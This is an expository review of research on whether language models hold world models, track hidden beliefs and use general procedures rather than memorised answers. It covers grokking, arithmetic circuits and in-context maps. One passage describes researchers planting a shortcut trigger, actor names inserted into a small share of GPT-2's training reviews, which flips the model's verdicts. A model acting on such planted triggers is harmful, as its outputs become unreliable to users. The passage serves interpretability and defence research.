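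A small transformer succeeded in 25.8 per cent of these tests. When Guo and Liu added each cell's neighbourhood in the previous grid to that cell's token, the success rate rose to 99.9 per cent. They had built in the assumption that rules are local, but the network still had to infer each particular rule from the eight grids. A larger transformer without this help reached 85.6 per cent, so the design made success more reliable but was not essential.

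Broader tests of physics have also found limited generality. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five network designs on eight kinds of physical dynamics. How well each design generalised depended on the kind of physics, the time scale and the starting conditions. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models that process images and text, including two leading commercial ones. The models did reasonably well on common-sense questions about physical scenes but struggled with Newtonian physics. Neither study rules out that a model has a law but fails to apply it. That possibility is worth taking seriously because the taxi model made errors even though its map was largely accurate.

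### Whether capable agents must have a model

Predicting orbits well does not require Newton's law, but some abilities may require a predictive model of some kind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind about *agents*, systems that choose actions to reach goals. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The probability P that an action taken in one state leads to another stays fixed over time. The agent can see the full state, and its choices involve no randomness.

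The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

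Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. Someone offers the agent a choice between two goals for its next 100 pushes: the door opens at most k times, or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching near k = 30, so the switching point reveals the probability. If δ is 0.1, the error for this door is at most 0.048 when n is 201 and 0.015 when n is 2,001.

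The theorem depends on the goals being varied and long. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at reaching a desired state in a single step while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Full competence may matter less in practice than in the theorem. They trained agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

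Other papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or cannot see the full state. But Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent need not know the underlying world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) requires only good average performance. Nayebi points out that no such theorem can show that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test.

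Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, find that the original theorem has limited scope. Consider an agent that is less than optimal and chooses each action from the goal and the current state alone. For any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently long goal on which the agent fails more often than that. They therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time, which suits real agents better because they are usually good at some tasks and bad at others.

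The theorem implies less about understanding than the paper's title suggests. An agent "contains" a world model in this sense if someone can calculate the transition probabilities from its choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this does not show what the agent knows or that it uses the model to plan. Real networks are too small to store the right action for every history and goal, but an imaginary agent that did so, like Block's machine with its stored conversations, would satisfy the theorem even though no part of it represented the probabilities.

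The recovered model is also only a list of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. A list of how a spacecraft moves between small cells of space could be accurate without containing the inverse-square law, so it would be more like the table of falling distances than the formula.

Nayebi proves that even an exact list of probabilities leaves some what-if questions open. Suppose pushing a door opens it half the time, and so does pulling it. An agent that knows both probabilities may still be unable to tell, after a push fails, whether a pull would have worked on that occasion. The probabilities are the same whether the door always opens to exactly one of the two or the two outcomes are unrelated, so the agent can answer only if it also knows how the door works.

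## Testing whether the representation adapts to new context

Othello has the same rules in every game, and Manhattan's streets stayed the same between taxi journeys, so a network could learn one set of states in training and keep using it. Text is less stable. A word can mean different things in different sentences, so a model has to choose among meanings it has already learned. The situation behind a text can change without being mentioned, so the model has to update its estimate of something hidden. A prompt can also give a familiar word a role it never had in training, which requires the model to form a new representation from the prompt alone. Success at one of these tasks is only weak evidence of success at the others.

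### Choosing among known meanings

The earlier example of "bank" shows the least demanding kind of adaptation. The model's weights already contain both meanings, and attention can select one by roughly adding up evidence from the neighbouring words. "Water" and "mud" count towards the riverside, while "loan" and "deposit" count towards the financial institution.

A harder test uses a sentence in which most of the words favour the wrong meaning, such as "After a wet day fishing on the river, Ann phoned the bank". Only "phoned" shows that this bank is a business. If the activations at "bank" still carried the financial meaning, simply counting associated words would be a poor explanation of how the model arrived at it. A researcher could then replace those activations with ones from a sentence about a riverbank and check whether the model predicts a different continuation.

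Even very small pieces of language are often ambiguous. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) give the example of the English suffix "-s", which marks a plural in "trees", possession in "Dylan's" and verb agreement in "runs". They argue that any system that handles language must represent its uncertainty between such readings and revise it as evidence arrives, which makes choosing a meaning a simple case of updating a belief.

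### Updating a belief about a hidden state

In this research, a *belief* is a list of probabilities, one for each state that the source of a text might be in. The term does not imply that a model is convinced of anything. Suppose a diary records whether each day is sunny or rainy, but not whether the weather is in a settled or an unsettled spell. A settled day has an 80 per cent chance of sun, and an unsettled day has an 80 per cent chance of rain. After each day, the spell has a 90 per cent chance of continuing and otherwise switches to the other kind.

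Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. For each possible entry x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose number in row i and column j is the probability that the weather in state i produces x and then moves to state j. Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the numbers in ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

With the settled spell listed first, the table for rain has rows (0.18, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.72). A reader who starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees "rain" gets (0.13, 0.37), then divides by the sum to get (0.26, 0.74). A second rainy day raises the probability of an unsettled spell to 0.84, and a sunny day after that lowers it to 0.55. If the same three entries had come in the order sun, rain, rain, the probability would have been 0.77, so it depends on the order of the words as well as their counts.

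*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent beliefs about the hidden state of the process that generates their input. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The correct beliefs for this process form a fractal inside the triangle, and a linear probe recovered that fractal from the final layer's activations. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the probe placed every point near the middle of the triangle, which showed that the probe alone had not created the pattern.

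In another experiment, the process produced two random bits and then a third, which was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. The first bit therefore doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the transformer's activations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that would matter only later, although the probe had to combine activations from all the layers to recover them.

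They did not test whether the transformer used these beliefs or how it computed them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied the computation in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Bayes' rule calculates each belief from the previous one, whereas attention draws on all the earlier tokens at once. They found that attention in one-layer transformers starts from the belief that is appropriate before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with smaller corrections for more distant ones.

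In the weather example, rain on the latest day would add 0.24 to the starting probability of 0.5, and rain on the day before would add 0.19. The total is 0.93 instead of the correct 0.84, and a third rainy day would take it above 1, the maximum for a probability. The transformer's attention layer produced distorted beliefs of this kind, but after the multi-layer perceptron that followed, the activations closely matched the correct beliefs.

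Such beliefs are harder to find in models of ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden states behind the text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden state. He arranged eight unrelated feature directions in a ring and steered a language model along one of them while it wrote ordinary-looking text, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. He then trained a small transformer (110 million weights) on the text alone. A probe identified the active direction from the transformer's activations 57.7 per cent of the time. An ideal observer who knew exactly how each direction affected the writer would have identified it 76.2 per cent of the time.

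The probe matched the ideal observer's full beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But a control transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore seems to come from inferring the current direction from its effect on the words, and only a small part from learning how the hidden state moves.

Sarfati and colleagues studied Llama-3.2-1B, a model already trained on ordinary text. They gave it 1,000 random numbers centred on 300, then switched abruptly to numbers centred on 700. The centre of its predictions moved quickly. Their spread first widened, as expected if the model had become less certain, and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value.

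The activations for different centres lay along a curve. When the researchers pushed them in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predictions around 500 became far too spread out. Following the curve largely avoided this. So the model's output depends on these activations, and a single direction describes them poorly. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports similar experiments on a story's emotion or genre. Probes could track the model's changing estimates, and steering towards sadness often made the model predict anger too.

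Researchers have less evidence about hidden states that they did not choose in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B and found 13 groups of latents that might each encode a belief over three or four possibilities. In five groups, the combination of latents predicted the next token better than any single latent did, as it should if the group encodes a mixture. Only one of the five, which seems to distinguish first, second and third person, also did well when Levinson steered it. Random groups of latents did about as well on this steering test as most of the real groups, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

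### Forming a new arrangement from the prompt

In all these cases, training could have prepared the model for the possible states. But a prompt can also introduce something training did not cover, such as a new product called "strawberry". Learning a new pattern from the prompt, without any change to the weights, is called *in-context learning*. In *ICLR* (short for in-context learning of representations), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether in-context learning changes how a model represents familiar words.

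Researchers placed 16 unrelated words, including "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. The prompt did not mention the grid and consisted only of a long random walk on it, in which each word was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each word over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Once the prompt included enough of the walk, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid.

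To measure this without relying on a picture, they used the *Dirichlet energy*,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. Since it would also be low if all the words had similar vectors, one can divide it by the same sum over all pairs. Suppose apple, bird and sand lie in a row. If their representations are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the result is 2/6. If bird and sand change places, it is 5/6.

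In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it. The new context did not always replace old meanings. When the researchers arranged the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the usual order remained in the two main directions of variation and the new one appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order.

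They also shifted the last word's activations along the two main directions to the position of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the shift. They describe the causal role as real but incomplete.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 blog post, offers a simpler explanation. An *induction circuit* is a pair of attention mechanisms that together copy from earlier in the prompt. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the model predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, each word is always followed by one of its neighbours, so copying gives valid answers without any map.

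In the post's experiments on the same model, the researchers switched off parts of the attention layers, known as heads. Accuracy was normally about 0.90. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it to about 0.85, while switching off the four heads that did most of this copying lowered it to about 0.60. With 32 copying heads off, accuracy fell to about 0.40, but the grid remained. The grid broke down when the researchers instead switched off the heads that carry information from each word to the next.

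Those heads could also produce the grid as a by-product, because they mix each word's vector with that of the previous word, which is always a neighbour. When the researchers took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours, a plot of the results showed a clear grid. The post acknowledges that this does not explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, even though the heads are active from the start. The explanation may be compatible with the 57 per cent result, because if the two main directions partly encode which word is present, shifting them could make the circuit copy what had followed the other word.

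Copying may not fully explain how the model continues a walk on the grid. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a condition designed to separate copying from knowledge of the grid. With long contexts, the model still favoured true neighbours. But copying can explain most of the success when the task is to continue the walk, so a better test requires the model to use the grid for a different task.

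### Encoded but not used

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) set such a task. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it, and the model had to name the partner of a new word. Words two steps apart never follow one another in the walk, so the model cannot copy the answer. The researchers call a state *inert* for a task if it is present in the activations but has no causal effect on the answer. An inert state encodes information but is not a representation for that task, in the sense of "representation" used so far.

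The tests used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The arrangement formed in the activations, but the models' best accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid was only about 40 per cent. When the prompt instead listed each word with its coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent. Those models could evidently learn the rule from examples, so their main difficulty was with the map. The words' vectors also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk.

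Even 40 per cent may overstate how much the models used the grid. With a one-step rule, a model that guessed any neighbour seen in the walk would be right a third of the time. With the two-step rule, the six examples use 12 of the 16 words, which leaves the word in the question and three others, one of which is the answer. A model that just avoided words from the examples could therefore also be right a third of the time.

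In a simpler experiment, Lepori and colleagues asked the models only to continue the walk. The models did this reliably when the walk was part of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The arrangement had formed about equally well in both cases, which is good evidence that a model can form an arrangement without being able to use it reliably.

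The researchers also tested four *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some had partial success when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt supplied coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' activations, so the researchers could not tell whether the models formed a map but didn't use it. All four models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

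A newer paper by Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), suggests that the failure depends a good deal on the prompt. They put complete worked demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration had its own walk, examples of the rule and an answer, but the words were in different places, so the model could not copy the answer from an earlier demonstration. This improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. Demonstrations on grids of a different shape also helped.

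The researchers examined three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, to find out why. A probe could recover which words were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations. But the information lay in almost entirely different directions in the two cases, so a probe trained with demonstrations failed without them. Removing the map from the activations also did more damage when there were demonstrations, even after the researchers allowed for the effect of removing random directions.

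Matsutani and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations moved the map to where later layers could use it, without improving the map itself. This fits the earlier point that a later layer responds only to certain directions, so whether it can use information can depend on where that information is represented. Their control does not rule out that the intervention removed something else the task needs, and they discuss elimination of used words as another source of improvement. Still, given this result, the earlier failures are weak evidence that such models cannot use a map formed in the prompt. Demonstrations drawn from different worlds also helped on Othello, on web tasks and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a new rule from a few examples.

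### Using a map and making one

The grid task requires a model to obtain a map and then use it. Wu separates these abilities with an example of two systems that have the same six-location map. Both answer every question about that map correctly, but only one can build a new map from reports about another environment. Both compute their answers with a search procedure that provably finds a shortest route, rather than just looking them up, so an observer can trust their answers even to untested questions. They may also have learned the map in the same way, before one lost its learning procedure.

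The example shows only that being able to use a map does not guarantee being able to make one. Wu does not claim that any actual network resembles the second system, and accepts that knowing how a network works could give us reason to think it can probably learn new maps. Direct evidence requires a test with a new map, and what such a test shows depends on what the system receives as input.

| What the system receives | What success is evidence of |
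|---|---|
| Questions about a map it already has | Applying a map |
| A full description of a new map | Acquiring a map from a description |
| Observations that are sufficient to work out a new map | Acquiring a map from observations |
| Only the opportunity to explore or ask | Choosing informative observations |
| Questions after an interruption, without the original material | Retaining a map |

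The grid experiments fit this scheme well, since a list of coordinates is a description and a random walk is a set of observations. The open models that Lepori and colleagues tested were therefore much better at acquiring a map from a description than from observations. The demonstrations that Matsutani and colleagues added are stronger evidence that a model can acquire a map from observations, because the arrangement in the final question was new and removing the map made the answers worse. The taxi model has shown only the first ability in the table.

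None of the grid experiments tests whether a model can choose its observations, because the researchers supplied the walks. Wu illustrates the difference between choosing observations and learning from them with two learners trying to identify a rule for classifying 16 kinds of device. Both would reach the right conclusion from the same informative data, and both may ask 16 questions. One asks about each kind once, while the other learns nothing because it asks 16 times about a kind that every candidate rule classifies the same way. The experiments also do not test retention, because the walk stays in the prompt while the model answers.

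Wu argues that a model with fixed weights can still acquire a representation in its temporary states, as the grid experiments suggest. A success is evidence about the whole system that achieved it. For example, some programs for solving ARC puzzles use a language model to propose many candidate rules, then check each rule against the examples and run one that fits. Their success is evidence that the combination can find new rules, but it does not show that the model could do so alone.

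A model that could not make new maps might still have the concepts or understanding that its existing maps support. Most people learned what a prime number or a continent is from someone else and could not have worked it out from observations. Wu therefore leaves open what having a concept requires. The distinction between making maps and having them matters more when someone relies on a model in an unfamiliar domain because it is skilled in a familiar one, since the model would first have to learn how things are arranged in the new domain.

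## Telling general procedures from memorised answers and shortcuts

A model can answer a question correctly because it memorised the answer in training, because it relies on an incidental cue that usually goes with that answer, or because it carries out a procedure that works for every question of that kind. According to the echo view, language models have no such procedures. Correct answers to familiar questions could be produced in any of the three ways, so researchers keep some questions out of training, alter others so that the explanations predict different answers, or work out what the network computes. Many of them study arithmetic, because it is clear what a general procedure would have to do.

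### Generalising long after memorising

Modular addition restarts the count after a fixed number, as a clock does after 12. Nine hours after 7 o'clock is 4 o'clock, so 7 + 9 = 4 modulo 12. A small network could store every such sum, but if researchers train it on only some of the sums and test it on the others, the stored answers won't help it with the rest.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind. They gave each number its own symbol, so the networks received no information about digits or order. One network, trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 training steps. It got very few of the other entries right until about step 100,000, and needed nearly a million steps to master them. They named this late generalisation *grokking*. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one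 researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

At step 10,000 this network had only memorised the training half of its table, and its near-perfect score on that half did not show that it would later generalise. On some other tables, networks never got past memorisation. Those trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 did not generalise in the training time available, even with 95 per cent of the table, and Power and colleagues concluded that they had in effect only memorised it. The same design can therefore memorise one table and find a rule for another.

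*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that the change from memorised answers to a general procedure is less sudden than it looks. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113. The network memorised these sums during about the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it built up a general procedure and came to rely on it even for sums it had memorised, while its results on new sums hardly changed. Those results improved sharply only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network discarded its memorised answers.

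The researchers attribute this to *weight decay*, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A compact procedure needs less total weight than thousands of stored answers, so the rule favours it. Their networks generalised only with weight decay or something similar. But Power and colleagues had seen late generalisation without weight decay, so it cannot be the only cause.

A network can also learn a general procedure without delay. With enough training data, results on old and new sums improve together. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), no model size showed a delay in all ten runs for the moduli 193, 197 and 199.

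It is less clear whether large language models go through such a change. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten stages in the training of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. The model had memorised many more training samples by the time its scores rose on maths and coding tests than when they rose on common-sense questions. They also paired groups of training texts with groups of test questions, and found that the delay between memorising the texts and answering the questions differed for each pair. Part of this result follows from the method, because they grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so a late group was bound to show a late rise.

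### A clock inside the network

Nanda and colleagues also worked out the network's procedure, which is to represent each number as an angle on a circle and add the angles. With modulus 12, each step could be 30 degrees, which puts 7 at 210 degrees and 9 at 270. These add up to 480 degrees. A full turn returns to the start, so 480 degrees is the same position as 120, which is 4.

The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to combine them with a trigonometric identity,

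cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle per step. For 7 and 9, this gives (−0.87 × 0) − (−0.5 × −1) = −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

Σ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the sum runs over several values of w, called frequencies. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. The network needs more than one frequency because neighbouring answers score almost as well on a slow circle, while a fast circle gives several answers the maximum. The table shows the scores of six possible answers to 7 + 9 modulo 12.

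| Angle per step | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 90° | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 150° | 0.50 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real network, with modulus 113, used five frequencies, and the formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. Removing any one of these frequencies made its predictions clearly worse. Predictions improved when everything except the five frequencies was removed from its output, with the penalty falling by 70 per cent. If the circles were only a by-product of some other method, removing everything else should have ruined the answers.

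Modular multiplication at first seemed to need a messier method because analyses found nearly every frequency in the network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how the network was analysed. The network converts multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so the network can find 2 × 6 by adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵ = 5. Researchers had missed this simple structure by looking for it in the wrong terms, as they had with the black and white discs in Othello.

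These networks show that training on examples can produce something other than stored examples. But each network learned only one small table, so they don't show what training produces in a model of ordinary text.

### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for such a procedure in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024. They asked it questions such as which month comes eight months after June. The model uses ordinary addition rather than adding on a clock of twelve, even though language models arrange the months in a circle. In this example, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

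The researchers tested this with interchange interventions. When they moved the internal state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and such swaps worked about as often as the model answered month questions correctly without a swap. They also moved states from month questions into plain sums, and the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although both have the answer March, so the state carried the sum rather than the name of the month.

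Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's perceptron. They represent the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle of period 20 can distinguish 14 from 4, 9 and 19, which all fall at the same point on the circle of period 5. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that perceptron cut it only to 86. The model also used the same neurons for calculations with months, weekdays and hours, which is hard to reconcile with it storing separate facts about each.

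The circles do not distinguish 14 from 114, so the hundreds must come from something else. The model also converts sums back to months less reliably than it adds. Most of its errors within one cycle occurred when the answer passed the end of the year. Even when it answered a month question wrongly, the intervention often revealed the right sum. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models work the same way.

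### Procedures made of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of similar models, reached a more sceptical conclusion. According to the study, Llama3-8B and three other language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. For example, when Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range somewhat more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number.

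Many weak hints of this kind can single out an answer. Suppose one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results that end in 8, and a third for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, and of these only 158 fits the third.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the heuristics matter by switching off one type at a time. Accuracy on the sums to which that type applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other sums fell less. They also looked at why the model sometimes fails, and found that it had plenty of heuristics for the sums it got wrong, but that these supported the right answer less strongly than they did on sums it got right.

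The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A neuron that is active for every tenth sum looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but the clock network also combines hints that are individually ambiguous. Queloz and Beckmann warn that finding a crude heuristic in a model does not show that the model lacks a sound procedure, since several heuristics can be reliable together. They cite Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds by two parallel routes. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation may also coexist in one model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats how language models do arithmetic as an open question.

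It therefore seems better to ask which cases the combination covers than whether its parts count as algorithms. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether it covers different wordings. Llama-3-8B solved 97 per cent of multiplications written as computer code, 75 per cent written in symbols and 65 per cent written as word problems. Yet many of the same neurons were important in all three. When the model failed a problem in symbols but solved it as code or a word problem, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of these failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

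Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit. The evidence for this is weaker than the repair rate suggests, because the copied activations came from late layers processing the same sum and may already have contained the finished answer. The experiment shows that the last stage uses a common format, but not that the model calculates the answer in the same way for every wording.

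### Cues that happen to work

A shortcut can produce good results even if it has nothing to do with the subject. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one while training GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, using one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

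On reviews with their original names, the model was right 77 per cent of the time. When the researchers inserted the actor associated with the opposite verdict, accuracy fell to 44 per cent, which is worse than guessing. When the names appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model misjudged every review that had a misleading name. Much of the effect came from a few attention heads in late layers, which picked up the name and pushed the model towards one verdict. Switching off such heads greatly reduced the effect and did little other damage.

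Eshuijs and colleagues show how few examples can create a shortcut, but they do not measure how often shortcuts arise when nobody plants them. An ordinary test would not have revealed the planted shortcut, because test reviews from the same source would pair the same actors with the same verdicts. As with Clever Hans, someone has to suspect the cue before they can test for it.

### Changing the rules

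The reverse test changes something that ought to change the answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with altered rules. One task was addition in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 62 is 100 rather than 89. The models often did better than chance under the altered rules but consistently worse than under the usual ones. The researchers concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures specific to the usual version of each task.

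Such a failure is not by itself evidence of memorised answers. A child who can add any two numbers in base 10 but cannot add in base 9 has a general procedure with a limited scope. The 28 neurons in Llama are a similar case. They add months, hours and plain numbers, but the circular representations they use suit base 10. The model could answer questions about weekdays, months and hours, but it could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

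A model may also have a suitable procedure that other mechanisms outweigh. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2025 study of models that failed to balance parentheses. Amplifying the models' reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved enormously. More recently, Guo and Liu's transformers inferred rules for cellular automata that were absent from their training data, which they could not have done by recalling memorised answers to earlier rules. However, this result does not show how well a general language model handles altered rules.

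### Right answers by unintended rules

In 2023, Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published ConceptARC, a test of the rule a solver uses as well as the answer it gives. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Each group of puzzles is based on a simple concept, such as "inside" or "above and below".

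A solver can produce the correct grid without using the concept being tested. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the topmost object, and in every example the topmost object also has the colour with the lowest code number. Keeping the object with the lowest code number would then also solve every example, but it could fail if the colours changed.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models such as OpenAI's o3 to solve grid puzzles and state the rules they used. When the puzzles were given as text, the best models were as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended concept far less often. When the puzzles were given as images, accuracy dropped sharply, but in many cases the models stated the intended rule and failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning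 on text and probably understated it on images.

This evidence depends on the models' stated rules, and a model's description of its method can differ from the method it used, as happens when Claude describes how it adds numbers. A stronger test would use new grids on which the intended rule and the stated rule give different answers.

### Searching the training text

If a model is repeating a memorised answer, that answer should appear in its training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions they usually did not, but many showed how to solve problems of the same type, for example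 with a formula or code. This suggests that the models had learned methods from their training data, although the influence estimates are approximate.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used a more direct check in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The researchers then searched the training text for the phrase that contained the difference.

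For five types of grammatical rule, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy first on pairs whose phrase had occurred word for word in training, and later on the other pairs. A sixth type showed no delay. To check whether the delay came from the sizes of the two groups, Muckatira and colleagues compared it with the delays in 1,000 random divisions of the same pairs. This control does not rule out the possibility that the phrases found in training contain more common words, which a model would learn sooner anyway. The later success matters more for the echo view, because it involved phrases the models had not seen. This rules out verbatim copying, but the models could still have relied on word patterns from similar phrases.

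### Proofs that nobody had written

Proofs of open problems are the clearest cases of answers missing from the training text. In November 2026, an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the system belongs to the startup Physical Superintelligence, ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks each logical step, has verified the proof, and Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through and understood it.

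The system cannot have recalled this proof, because no proof was known. Block's imaginary machine could have printed it only if its programmers had found it first. The system also could not have succeeded with text that merely resembles a proof, because Lean would have rejected it. The proof surely uses known definitions and techniques, as human proofs do, but somebody or something still had to combine them correctly.

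Such results can also differ from the majority opinion in the training text. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof about the exponent that measures how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers had expected this exponent to be 2, so a system that repeated the prevailing view would have been wrong.

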